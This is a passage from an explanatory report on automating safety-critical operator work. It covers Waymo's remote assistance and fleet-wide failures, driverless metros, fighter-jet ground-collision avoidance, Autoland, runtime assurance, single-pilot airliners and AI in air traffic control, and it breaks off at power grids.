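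Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide in February 2026 for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 (Waymo, 2026). At four million miles a week, the fleet covered about 340 miles for each hour an agent worked, far too many for anyone to supervise continuously. Waymo doesn't say how many requests the agents get, so these figures don't show how often a car needs advice. Cruise, a General Motors company that competed with Waymo until 2023, said its cars were getting remote help 2–4% of the time.

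Waymo told Ed Markey, a Democratic senator, that its agents "do not directly control, steer, or drive the vehicle". The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) describes one possible exception. The American team that deals with crashes and the emergency services can prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 miles an hour to get out of a traffic lane, but the company said the team had done this only in training. Video and instructions take about 150 milliseconds to travel one way from American centres and 250 from abroad, according to TechYes (2026). This delay matters much less for advice than it would for steering.

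The company is right that these people don't drive, but their advice can still cause an error. In January 2026 a Waymo in Austin stopped near a school bus and sent a query to a remote agent about whether the bus had its warning signals on. The agent wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arm. TechYes lists the case among several safety incidents involving remote agents. All seven companies that Senator Markey questioned said their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. But a car that requests help because it can't interpret the scene is poorly equipped to check the answer, and Markey's office argues that the federal investigation of a Waymo incident casts doubt on the companies' claim.

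### Failures that affect a whole fleet

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation contributed to a blackout that cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and put out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a human agent that it is safe to go. Waymo later said that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that so many requests for confirmation came at once that a backlog formed. Cars waiting in the road for confirmation blocked traffic, and the company suspended its service. In a filing to California's regulator, Waymo acknowledged two cases in which emergency personnel had to take over a car and move it.

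Asking remote staff for help is a sensible precaution when one car is confused, but it stops working when the same event confuses hundreds of cars, because they all depend on the same staff. If 70 agents each need 30 seconds per request, they can handle 140 requests a minute. If 300 arrive each minute, the queue grows by 160 a minute. Human drivers also drove slowly through the dark junctions, but they didn't have to wait for remote staff to reply.

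Waymo responded by giving its software more information about regional power cuts, so that cars would cross dark junctions more decisively. That should help with the next blackout, but a failed mobile network or an earthquake could cause the same kind of queue. Crash rates would not have revealed this weakness, because a stopped car usually doesn't hit anything.

Cars that run the same software can also repeat the same mistake. In December 2023, a Waymo in Phoenix hit a pickup that was being towed backwards, because the way the pickup was facing led the software to misjudge how it would move. A few minutes later, a second Waymo hit the same pickup. Two human drivers might also have hit it, but the second would have had no special reason to repeat the first one's mistake. Waymo corrected the software across its fleet and later recalled it, which for a driverless car usually means an update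 rather than a visit to a garage.

A correction shared across a fleet doesn't always work the first time. In autumn 2025 the Austin school district reported that Waymos kept illegally passing stopped school buses. Waymo updated the software and in December recalled it in more than 3,000 cars, but the district went on reporting violations. Teoh and colleagues also mention a federal investigation of a Waymo that struck a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. By July 2026, CBT News was reporting "a string of recent recalls" at the company.

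Emergency scenes are difficult for driverless cars for a similar reason, since police officers and firefighters may direct traffic against the normal rules. By August 2023 the San Francisco Fire Department had recorded more than 50 cases of driverless cars getting in its crews' way. Crash statistics don't capture this danger, because a car that blocks a fire engine can put someone's life at risk without crashing.

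A fleet can also stop for legal reasons. In October 2023 a vehicle in San Francisco threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which dragged her. California suspended the company's driverless permits, Cruise halted driverless service everywhere, and General Motors later gave up on the business. Cruise's passengers could take another taxi, but if one company's software ran a country's emergency call centres, a regulator who found a dangerous fault would have to choose between keeping the software running and leaving calls unanswered.

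### Tesla, Cruise and the Chinese services

Waymo's results don't show that driverless cars in general are safe. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that other companies in the American data don't publish their driverless mileage, so their crash rates can't be calculated. Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat who could stop the car. Those early rides were supervised autonomy and shouldn't be counted as replacement, because the employee's attention could have contributed to their safety.

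Cruise had 41 reportable driverless crashes in the IIHS data. Its cars were probably or possibly the main contributor in 22% of them, compared with 16% for Waymo. This suggests that Cruise's cars drove somewhat worse than Waymo's, but the numbers are small, and most of Cruise's crashes happened in San Francisco.

In China, Baidu said in late 2025 that its Apollo Go service was providing 250,000 driverless rides a week, a similar scale to Waymo's. That volume shows that the service works well enough for daily use, but showing that it is safer than local drivers would require crash reports, mileage and a human benchmark from the same streets. There is no public Chinese equivalent of the IIHS study.

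*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) includes companies that keep their mileage secret by comparing the mix of crash types in their reports with a national sample of crashes involving human drivers. Jang used a language model to sort the reports by type. The share of crashes that involved a single vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, depending on how Jang defined a crash worth reporting. Crashes in which one car turned across another's path also made up a smaller share, though that result depends more on the model having classified the descriptions correctly. The method can't show how often any company's cars crash, because a fleet could have the same mix of crashes as human drivers and crash twice as often.

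### Is the comparison fair?

A common objection is that Waymo chose easy places to drive. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that the cars use only urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. Waymo replies that its benchmark covers people driving in the same areas. That answers the charge that its cars had an unfair advantage, but it doesn't show how they would do elsewhere. Waymo acknowledges that its data include little or no snow.

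Waymo's measured safety advantage depends heavily on the human benchmark, even within one city. In San Francisco, Waymo compares itself with a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while IIHS uses 1.27. Waymo's figure is higher partly because it adds unreported crashes and gives more weight to the busy districts where its cars work. Both adjustments are reasonable, but they make the reduction look larger. In a deliberately harsh comparison, Waymo's current rate for all its cities, 0.67, is still 55% lower than the unadjusted human rate from IIHS, 1.49. The size of Waymo's advantage is therefore uncertain, but the advantage doesn't result only from its choice of benchmark.

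National averages would be a worse benchmark. Waymo (2026) found that drivers on surface streets in Memphis were involved in fatal crashes at 8.4 times the rate of drivers in Boston. A driverless car could have a lower fatal crash rate than the national average and still make Boston's streets more dangerous.

Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) argues instead that being safer than people is not safe enough. The human average used for comparison includes drivers who are drunk or looking at their phones. Waymo defends this benchmark because it shows how its cars affect safety on today's roads, and Teoh and colleagues consider both it and a stricter standard legitimate. Waymo also points to a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than recent models with human drivers. The study addresses the objection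 that the average car is old, but not the one about drunk drivers. For someone choosing between a Waymo and an ordinary taxi, the best comparison would be with a sober professional, but Waymo says no public data allow this.

Much of the evidence also comes from Waymo, which supplies the mileage, even for the IIHS study, and writes the descriptions that researchers read. Jang found that this wording matters. In 26 crashes, the damage indicated that the driverless car had hit the other vehicle, but the language model, which read the operators' accounts, agreed in only seven. Jang therefore used the location of the damage for that part of the analysis.

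The IIHS study may have missed some crashes for the same reason. It left out 308 of Waymo's driverless crashes as too minor for a reasonable person to report, but about 16% of such crashes across all companies had police involvement. Adding back 16% of the 308 would raise Waymo's rate from 1.28 to about 2.3 crashes per million miles, still 44% below the human rate of 4.06. Companies would find it harder to hide a large number of injuries, because they must report them by law and the other people involved can complain.

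About half of the Waymos in the IIHS crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to hurt. Jang estimates that this accounts for about 42% of the difference in how often driverless and human crashes cause injuries. Empty cars can't explain Waymo's airbag results, because the airbags open whether or not anyone is inside.

### Beyond driving

The argument against delay applies to any operator's job in which a machine has a better record. It is especially strong where operators are scarce, because a system that takes an emergency call nobody else would answer only has to be better than no answer. But the argument depends on evidence that the machine does better, which is unusually easy to gather for driving. Waymo's cars repeat similar tasks over millions of miles a week, and each crash leaves physical evidence. Hostage negotiations are far rarer and vary more, so even a good system could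 take decades to build a comparable record.

Human drivers are also easier to outperform than most operators. Almost any adult can get a licence, and many drive when tired or drunk, whereas controllers and crisis negotiators are selected and trained, and work in teams. An 82% reduction relative to ordinary motorists is therefore very weak evidence of how a machine would compare with these operators.

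Waymo's cars can usually stop when they don't know what to do, although even stopping caused trouble in the blackout. Rescuers and negotiators often can't stop. Simultaneous requests are also a worse problem in rescue than on the road, because a disaster causes many emergencies at once. A dispatch system that refers its difficult calls to people would refer the most during an earthquake, so its managers would have to staff it for that day rather than an average one.

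## The case for full automation within fixed limits

People who hold the third view accept that machines handle some situations badly, and want to keep them out of those situations. They would narrow the operating domain until engineers can list nearly everything that matters in it, and build a fallback that works without anyone's help. Railways came closer to this decades before driverless taxis, which fit the description only partly because they share the street with everyone else and sometimes wait for remote staff.

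### Driverless metros

Kobe in Japan opened a driverless line in 1981, and Lille in France followed in 1983. Paris has run metro line 14 without drivers since 1998, and by the end of 2012 it had converted line 1, which dates from 1900. In 2018 the International Association of Public Transport counted 64 fully automated metro lines in 42 cities.

The software is mostly conventional and rule-based. One program drives the train and stops it at stations. A separate protection system, which engineers verify to a much stricter standard, calculates the highest speed at which the train could still stop before the next obstacle. If the train goes faster than that, the protection system applies the emergency brake, whatever the driving program commands.

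Builders also kept most hazards off the track. These lines have no level crossings or cyclists, and many have doors along the platform edge that open only when a train has stopped. Vancouver's older stations don't have these doors, so sensors stop the train if someone falls in front of it. The metros replaced drivers but still have people in a control room to deal with breakdowns and evacuations.

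Serious accidents on driverless lines have been rare, and most happened when an assumption failed. In Osaka in 1993 a driverless train ran past its last stop into the buffers, injuring more than 200 people. In Yokohama in 2019 a train left the terminus in the wrong direction and injured at least 14. A broken wire had kept the reverse command from reaching the motors, but the rest of the control system treated the train as having reversed. In Kuala Lumpur in 2021 the human fallback caused the crash, when an employee driving an empty train by hand on a normally driverless line hit a passenger train head-on and injured more than 200 people.

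This record shows that cities can run trains without drivers for decades. It is weaker evidence that software drives better than people, because many lines with drivers are also very safe and have the same protection systems and fenced track.

### Fighter jets that pull themselves up

In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 passed out over Arizona during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*).

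Auto GCAS compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the system waits until the last instant, then rolls the aircraft to wings level and pulls up at five times gravity. The pilot can override it but doesn't need to do anything. It replaces the pilot only for those few seconds. The U.S. Air Force requires it to prevent collisions and to activate only when necessary. These requirements conflict because an earlier pull-up is safer but would interrupt pilots who are flying low on purpose.

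Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. The US Air Force Research Laboratory, on its page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, and says the system can prevent 98% of F-16 crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. The counts depend partly on judgement, because nobody knows what a conscious pilot would have done a second later. According to the EurAsian Times, the Air Force Safety Center counts three saves for the F-22, another fighter, while Lockheed Martin accepts only one. But the Arizona case requires little judgement, and several more like it would justify a system that does little else.

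A version that also prevents mid-air collisions has made slower progress. AFRL showed in 2017 flight tests that the algorithms worked, but later reported that the jets still lacked a fast, encrypted data link for sharing their positions. They must share them continuously because a stored map can show terrain but not other aircraft.

### Autoland's first emergency

Garmin's Autoland is for small aircraft whose pilot can no longer fly. A passenger can activate it by pressing a button, or it can activate automatically. It selects an airport, flies there, lands and stops on the runway. It transmits its route and landing plans to air traffic controllers, NewsNation reports, but it can't process their replies, so controllers have to keep other aircraft out of its way. It handles only this type of flight, to a suitable runway, and people handle all others.

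Autoland's first use in a real emergency came on 20 December 2025. A Beechcraft King Air lost cabin pressure at 23,000 feet and the system activated automatically, according to FLYING Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real World Test*. King Air Magazine reports that the aircraft dated from 1984 and that its owners had only had Autoland for ten months. The two pilots, the only people on board, put on oxygen masks and left the system on, according to heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time*. It landed them safely near Denver.

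The flight showed that Autoland can complete a real emergency landing, but two conscious pilots were watching and could have taken over. It did not show that Autoland can do so when nobody can intervene, which is the situation Garmin designed it for. One success is also very little evidence about the failure rate, since a system that failed one time in five would still have an 80% chance of succeeding on its first landing.

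### Stability

Engineers trust systems like these partly because they can prove basic properties of them, such as stability. A controller is stable if the system it controls returns towards its target after a disturbance. Suppose a gust lifts an aircraft 100 feet above its assigned altitude, and each second the autopilot lowers it by a tenth of the remaining error. The aircraft starts down at 10 feet a second, slows as the error shrinks, and levels off at the assigned altitude. A badly tuned autopilot might check the altitude once a second and correct by 2.5 times the error. The aircraft would then go from 100 feet too high to 150 feet too low, then to 225 feet too high, and the swings would keep growing.

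In 1892 the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov published a way to prove stability without calculating every possible path. The engineer looks for a quantity V, similar to energy, that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and always falling:

V(0) = 0, and V(x) > 0 and dV/dt < 0 for every x ≠ 0

Here x is the error. The well-tuned autopilot obeys dx/dt = −0.1x. If V = x², then:

dV/dt = 2x × (−0.1x) = −0.2x²

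This is negative for any error, so one line of algebra covers every gust, provided the aircraft responds as the equation assumes. The same idea can establish safety. Because V never rises, a system that starts where V is below some value will stay there. If that whole region lies within safe limits, the system will never cross them.

This algebra is usually infeasible for a large neural network. The condition has to hold in every state, and testing a million states leaves the ones in between unchecked. Many networks consist of units that switch on or off depending on the input, and each pattern of switches gives the network a different formula. A hundred units allow up to 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10³⁰, and large networks have far more units. If the input is a camera image, engineers also lack an exact equation for how the next image depends on the steering. Researchers have proved stability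 for small networks in simple systems, but Hobbs and colleagues say that the complexity of learned controllers often rules out rigorous guarantees. Even starting the algebra is hard for a language-model agent, because there is no agreed way to measure how far a conversation is from its target.

### A monitor and a simple backup

Runtime assurance gets round this by proving something about a much simpler program. It works in four steps, which repeat many times a second:

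1. The complex controller, which could be a neural network or a person, proposes an action.
2. A monitor measures the state of the system and checks whether a simple backup controller could still keep it safe after that action.
3. If it could, the switching rule lets the action through. If not, the rule gives control to the backup.
4. The backup performs a manoeuvre that engineers have verified in advance, such as braking to a halt. It then returns control, either as soon as the system is safe or once some stricter condition holds.

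Auto GCAS works this way, with the human pilot as the complex controller. The protection system on a driverless train is much the same. Engineers have to verify the monitor, the switching rule and the backup, but they can retrain or replace the complex controller without repeating the proof. That is the method's main attraction for anyone who wants to use machine learning in dangerous work. The complex controller still has to perform well, because a train whose protection system stopped it every few minutes would be safe but useless. Hobbs and colleagues warn that the method should add to confidence in the complex controller, not substitute for that confidence.

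The monitor must predict where the system is heading, because a system can still be within its limits when it can no longer avoid breaking them. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which hasn't hit anything yet, although no controller could prevent the crash.

### The barrier condition, with numbers

Waiting until the last moment also means braking as hard as possible. A gentler method uses a control barrier function, h, which measures the safety margin and is zero at the edge of the safe region. The controller may do what it likes as long as the margin shrinks no faster than a chosen rate, α(h):

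dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

The function α is zero when h is zero and increases as h increases. The margin can therefore shrink quickly when it is large, but only slowly when it is small, and not at all once it reaches zero.

For example, a vehicle moving at 20 metres a second (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle, with brakes that can slow it by 5 metres per second every second, needs 20² ÷ (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. The margin h is the distance to the obstacle minus this stopping distance. The margin may shrink no faster than α(h), set here at half of h per second. When the obstacle is 60 metres away, the margin is 20 metres, so it may shrink by at most 10 metres a second. At constant speed it would shrink by 20. Braking reduces the stopping distance as well as the speed, and braking at half strength is just enough to bring the rate down to 10 metres a second.

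| Distance to obstacle | Margin h | Fastest the margin may shrink | What the filter allows at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 60 m | 30 m/s | Accelerating by up to 2.5 m/s² |
| 80 m | 40 m | 20 m/s | Holding speed |
| 60 m | 20 m | 10 m/s | Braking by at least 2.5 m/s² |
| 40 m | 0 m | 0 m/s | Full braking, 5 m/s² |

The filter changes the controller's proposed action only when that action would break the rule, and then as little as possible. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) points out that these filters can chatter, meaning that commands switch rapidly back and forth, and that they must continuously solve an optimisation problem, which takes computing power. The paper therefore favours switching to a backup where computing power and time are limited.

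### Where the guarantee stops

The proof assumes that the measurements are right. If the sensor reads 60 metres when the obstacle is 35 metres away, the monitor calculates a margin of 20 metres although the vehicle can no longer stop in time. An error about the vehicle is just as dangerous. If a wet road reduces braking to 3 metres per second every second, the stopping distance is about 67 metres, and a vehicle 60 metres away will crash even though the monitor reports a safe margin.

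In December 2020 an F-16 pilot lost his sense of direction in darkness and cloud over Michigan and dived into a forest. His aircraft didn't have the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), but it did have an older function that warns pilots when they are too low to pull up. The *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2021) explains that he would have heard no warning because the function needed the height from a radar on the aircraft's belly, which could not track the ground in such an extreme dive. Auto GCAS might not have saved him, since it relies on GPS and his receiver was not picking up any satellites.

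GPS can also be wrong without appearing to fail. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS) Addendum to Volume I* (2025) describes jamming, which blocks the satellite signal, and spoofing, which feeds the aircraft false information, as a growing problem around conflict zones. Engineers can add independent sensors and subtract the largest likely error from the margin. But a more cautious monitor intervenes more often when nothing is wrong, and people may then switch it off.

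Runtime assurance also needs a safe state for the backup to reach. A train can stop, but an aeroplane in flight can't, so Hobbs and colleagues suggest that its backup could fly in a circle, which works until the fuel runs out. Autoland goes further because it can reach a runway. An emergency call-taker has no equivalent when a caller's baby isn't breathing, because hanging up, waiting and transferring the call all delay urgent treatment.

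Finally, someone has to write the hazard as an inequality. This is easy for "stay 30 metres from the other aircraft", because instruments measure the distance and physics predicts how it will change. It is much harder for "don't make the hostage-taker feel humiliated", because no instrument measures humiliation and no physical law predicts it. Developers could train a second model to estimate the risk that he will shoot and block any sentence that raises it above a threshold. That might well help, but the monitor would be another learned system that nobody could verify. Simple rules, such as never revealing where the police are, would still be possible, but they would prevent only a few known mistakes and wouldn't show that the rest of the conversation was safe.

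### Airliners with one pilot awake

Airliners are a hard case for the third view. Autopilots already do most of the flying in cruise, but two pilots remain on duty to deal with failures. Manufacturers have proposed "extended minimum-crew operations", in which one pilot flies alone during cruise while the other sleeps. Later, a single pilot would operate the whole flight. Both plans must be at least as safe as flying with two pilots on duty.

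Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) report in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, a study for EASA, that that equal safety "can currently not be demonstrated" for the first plan. They combined earlier research, a survey of pilots, interviews with industry and two simulator experiments with solo periods of up to 150 minutes.

Much of the difficulty comes from using a sleeping person as the fallback. In an older simulation, pilots took 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague had become subtly incapacitated. Rutten and colleagues found no instrument that could detect the same range of problems as well as a pilot can. A pilot who has just woken may think poorly for up to 35 minutes, and several participants doubted that anyone would wait through a fixed recovery period during an emergency. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, people typically have 15 to 30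 seconds of useful consciousness in which to put on a mask, and it is unclear whether someone who has just woken could do that in time.

The pilot left in charge has problems too. In the simulator, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the solo period, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. One pilot chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the second pilot came back. The solo pilot also has to stay strapped in, although healthy pilots need a toilet about every two hours.

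Some results were favorable. Pilots rated the workload during solo flight as comfortable or lower, and crews handled an engine fire equally well with and without an interrupted rest. But the experiment had few participants, and the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began. Manufacturers also gave the researchers few details of the systems in development. The study therefore shows that nobody has yet made the safety case, but it leaves open whether someone could.

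Supporters of full automation can argue that the plan automates too little because it removes a pilot without giving the aircraft an automated fallback. If an airliner could divert and land with both pilots unconscious, slow detection and sleepiness would be much less dangerous. Airbus tested such technology on an A350 in 2023. It still wouldn't replace the second pilot's checks on decisions, and an airliner's flights are much harder to limit to a short list of conditions than those of a King Air with one urgent job.

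EASA had moved its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030 before the study came out, according to *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (Goytia, 2025). EASA now wants to develop a "smart cockpit" that monitors pilots' alertness and reduces their workload, and to try it with two pilots before considering fewer. Trying it with two pilots would produce evidence without relying on the new equipment to keep passengers alive.

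Opponents have taken the study as support for a permanent ban. IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, cited it in a paper for the International Civil Aviation Organization and argued that automation can't make up for a missing pilot without compromising safety. That goes beyond what Rutten and colleagues found. In December 2026 the International Transport Workers' Federation joined the pilots' campaign. In its *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*, one of the federation's leaders says that "one pilot means no backup", which is close to true of today's cockpits.

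American regulators have also become stricter about smaller jets. In September 2026 the FAA withdrew an authorisation that had let some Cessna Citations fly with one pilot, citing safety concerns and widespread noncompliance with the old rules (Godlewski, 2026, *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization*). Noncompliance is a problem for the third view too, because limits on where and how a system may operate protect people only if its owners follow them.

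EASA has not ruled out removing people altogether. According to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), its first proposed AI rules cover only systems that assist or work with people, but in June 2026 it extended its technical guidance to Level 3, where the human user may be absent. A second proposal will adapt the rules to particular parts of aviation, so aircraft and airports could end up with different limits.

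## AI in air traffic control, power grids and reactors

Autoland and driverless metros each do one well-defined job, while control room operators manage many aircraft, power lines or pumps at once, and each decision affects the next. Air traffic control offers the most direct evidence of how well AI does this, because a British project tested two programs on the exam that human trainees take.

### Hawk and Falcon take the trainees' exam

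NATS, which runs most of Britain's en route air traffic control, sends every new controller on a five-month basic course. The course includes about 30 practice exercises in a simulator and a final set that trainees don't see in advance. Project Bluebird rebuilt these exercises in its own simulator for its two prototypes, the rule-based Hawk and the optimiser Falcon, neither of which is a language model.

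For the exam, each program handled three 30-minute exercises while an instructor watched. The instructor marked each skill on a four-point scale and wrote a report giving reasons. A certified assessor then read all three reports and judged each skill satisfactory or unsatisfactory. There is no numerical pass mark. The assessor may forgive an isolated slip but not a pattern, and a candidate has to be satisfactory in every skill to pass. Carvell and colleagues report which skills the assessor judged satisfactory:

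| Program and date | Coordination | Planning | Controlling | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Hawk, January 2025 | No | No | No | No |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Falcon did well in coordination because its programmers required every plan to keep to the agreed exit from the sector. It lost marks for controlling because it looked for the most efficient path each time instead of using the orderly, repeatable methods that NATS teaches. Hawk's rules came from interviews with controllers, so instructors recognised more of what it did, but in January three of its aircraft missed their exit heights, one of them badly. The developers changed the rules to give exits more priority and to spot conflicts earlier, and in August every aircraft left at the agreed height.

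That improvement shows an advantage of rule-based programs. An instructor could describe a mistake in a sentence, and a programmer could find the rule behind it. With a neural network, the developers would have had to retrain it and check that nothing else had got worse.

The marks depend on the instructors' judgement, so the researchers tested how much instructors agree. They replayed each of 19 half-hour runs, some by trainees and some by the programs, to at least seven instructors. The average correlation between two instructors' rankings was 0.59, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. This agreement is only moderate, so different instructors could easily have changed a borderline grade. The instructors were as consistent about the programs as about the trainees.

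### Keeping aircraft apart and ensuring that they stay apart

In every exercise, both programs kept aircraft at least five nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. They failed on safety because NATS also requires controllers to *ensure* this separation by giving instructions that will keep aircraft apart even if something goes differently from the forecast.

Suppose two airliners 50 miles apart are flying towards each other, each at eight miles a minute. One is level at 34,000 feet. The other is at 30,000 feet, and its pilots want to climb to 36,000. If it climbs at 2,500 feet a minute, it will be 1,000 feet above the first aircraft after two minutes, with 18 miles still between them. A program that relies on this forecast would approve the climb.

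But the aircraft may be heavy and climb at only 1,500 feet a minute. After 45 ÷ 16 ≈ 2.8 minutes, the two will be five miles apart and the climbing aircraft will have reached about 34,200 feet. It will be only 200 feet above the other one, with less than 20 seconds before they meet.

A trained controller would first clear the second aircraft only to 33,000 feet, and let it climb further once the two had passed each other. Until then, it would stay at least 1,000 feet below the other aircraft, however slowly it climbed and even if the controller's radio failed. The drawback is that it would fly for a few minutes at a less efficient height.

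In August the assessor found that Hawk had failed to ensure separation six times and had given one unsafe instruction, which it corrected afterwards. That is seven errors in 90 minutes of traffic, or about one every 13 minutes. None led to a loss of separation, but 90 minutes is far too short to show how often such errors would.

This weakness looks fixable. Before issuing an instruction, a program could simulate it with a slow climb, a late turn and a strong wind, and reject it if any version brought the aircraft too close together. This check would be a form of runtime assurance. It is hard to choose how much deviation to allow for, because a program that planned for every possibility would leave so much space between aircraft that the sector could handle few of them.

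Even a full pass would not have meant that Hawk could replace a trainee who had finished the course. The exam left out radio communication, human factors and negotiating with neighbouring sectors to resolve conflicts, and it fixed the exit agreements in advance. The course is also only the first stage of training. According to Carvell and colleagues, ARGOS, a EUROCONTROL prototype, has come closest to automating controllers' decisions in real operations, but it wasn't yet in use and also relied on hand-written methods.

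### Language models on the radio

Hawk and Falcon can't talk to pilots, but language models might be able to fill that gap. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in the role of controller, using a 36-exchange transcript of a real flight, a Cessna's tour of San Francisco Bay. Each model replied to the pilot's transmissions one at a time, with its own earlier replies included in the conversation it saw.

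The researchers tried five sets of instructions, from a brief description of the role to a long list of rules. They tested each with and without a transcript of another flight as an example. They also varied whether the model saw its own earlier replies or those of the real controller. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 9 × 5 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 540 conversations.

Another language model, GPT-5.5, marked 4,500 of the replies on a scale of 1 to 5. The average was about 4.1 for handling callsigns and for brevity, but only 2.1 for whether the instruction was right. Even the best model, GPT-5.4, averaged 2.86 for correctness. GPT-5.5 saw only the replies most similar to the real controller's, which favoured the models. But it marked lower than a human expert, who re-marked 180 replies and gave an average of 3.79 for correctness where GPT-5.5 had given 2.89. The expert could see GPT-5.5's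 marks, which probably pulled the two sets closer. Both gave correctness their lowest marks.

A reply that sounds professional but gives the wrong instruction is more dangerous than an obviously confused one, because pilots and supervisors judge controllers partly by how they sound.

The longest set of rules produced the worst results. Models that followed it tended to answer "Roger" when the pilot needed an instruction. That answer then became part of the conversation history and made another "Roger" more likely. In one conversation, a model said it three times in a row and failed to hand the aircraft over to Hayward. When the researchers replaced the model's earlier replies with the real controller's, the model named the right facility and frequency. Correct history raised the average word-overlap score under these rules from 0.16 to 0.22 on a scale of 0 to 1, close to the 0.24 achieved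 with the simplest instructions.

Errors built up in this way mainly under the most heavily scripted instructions. Under the three least scripted sets, correct history made little difference to the overlap scores. The real controller's replies in that history also included wind and air pressure readings, and models that saw them began to invent their own.

The models had no radar, live weather or information about other traffic. A human controller given only the pilot's half of the conversation would also have had to guess. The low correctness scores therefore partly reflect missing information. Ghazanfari and colleagues conclude that better instructions can't supply it, and they recommend connecting models to live data. Until then, they would keep the models out of the control loop and use them to draft routine messages or run training simulators.

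The study also covers only one flight, in one area, with a pilot who followed a fixed script. A real pilot would have questioned a strange instruction, which might have exposed an error early. Stronger models have since replaced all nine that were tested, six of which were fairly small models that anyone can download. The results are weak evidence of how a current model would perform with a radar feed and a program like Hawk to check its instructions, and nobody appears to have published a test of that setup.

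### What the FAA's new software does

On 21 September 2026 the FAA began using an AI system called SMART around Washington, D.C. In *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, the agency describes it as a planning layer that works alongside existing systems. SMART doesn't separate aircraft, and the FAA says controllers remain responsible for that.

Planning traffic flows is less urgent than keeping aircraft apart, and mistakes are usually less dangerous. Suppose forecasters expect thunderstorms to leave room for only 40 of the 60 flights due to cross a region at five o'clock. Planners have hours to decide which of the other flights to delay on the ground and which to reroute, and a poor decision usually wastes time and fuel. A controller separating two aircraft has minutes at most, and a poor decision can kill everyone on board. Bad planning can affect safety indirectly,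 for instance by sending too many aircraft into a sector at once, but a controller can still intervene to prevent a collision.

SMART is an assistant that combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing, to forecast congestion and recommend routes and schedules. According to Quartz (2026), Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy described software that would flag scheduling conflicts up to 45 days ahead and suggest moving individual flights by a few minutes. BigGo Finance's *FAA Takes $875 Million AI Route Tool to All 22 Centers* (2026) reports that FAA specialists in Washington check the recommendations before passing them to control centres, where local controllers accept or reject them.

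The FAA is paying Air Space Intelligence $875 million over 12 years for SMART and the larger traffic-management system it belongs to. The company's product first helped airline dispatchers. A manager at Alaska Airlines told NPR (*The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace*, 2026) that dispatchers were sceptical until they saw the results. Critics, however, doubted that a tool for one airline's flights would work for the whole American airspace.

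The first results are small. The FAA says SMART had helped reroute 180 flights by 10 November, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight. That is fewer than four flights a day and a total saving of 30 hours of flying. The FAA has not said how many of these flights its planners would have rerouted anyway, so the figures don't show how much of the saving came from SMART.

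On the same day, the FAA extended SMART to all 22 en route centres. The expansion came after 50 days, but lawmakers had understood that a 90-day evaluation would come first, according to a 9 October letter published by the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (2026). The signatories had seen no safety tests and had heard that some staff got only a few days' notice, or none. They also feared that overworked staff would accept the software's recommendations without checking them enough.

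The controllers' union says the FAA didn't consult it on the design, testing or introduction of the system, BigGo Finance reports. A group of 24 House Democrats asked again on 24 November for evidence that the FAA had validated SMART, and raised reports of retaliation against employees who had questioned the pace (Ryan, 2026, *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout*). One earlier critic, Representative Don Beyer, had said that talking with the head of the FAA eased some of his worries (Graham, 2026, *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*).

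The lawmakers also mentioned a failure that stopped takeoffs nationwide on 13 November, three days after the expansion. The FAA blamed a telecommunications problem and ruled out SMART as the cause. SMART doesn't send information directly into the air traffic control system, which limits the harm a software fault could do. But this doesn't resolve the complaint about testing, because people can still pass bad advice from SMART to controllers.

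SMART also won't relieve the shortage of controllers by itself. The FAA employed about 11,000 in April 2026, short of its target of 12,563, according to PolitiFact. Better planning may make a shift less hectic, but each open sector still needs a controller to run it.

### Power grids

Grid operators face a version of the problem that Hawk failed on. Electricity spreads over every available path between power stations and customers, in proportions that physics determines, so operators can't send it down a chosen line. They can only change how much each power station produces, or open and close switches to alter the available paths.

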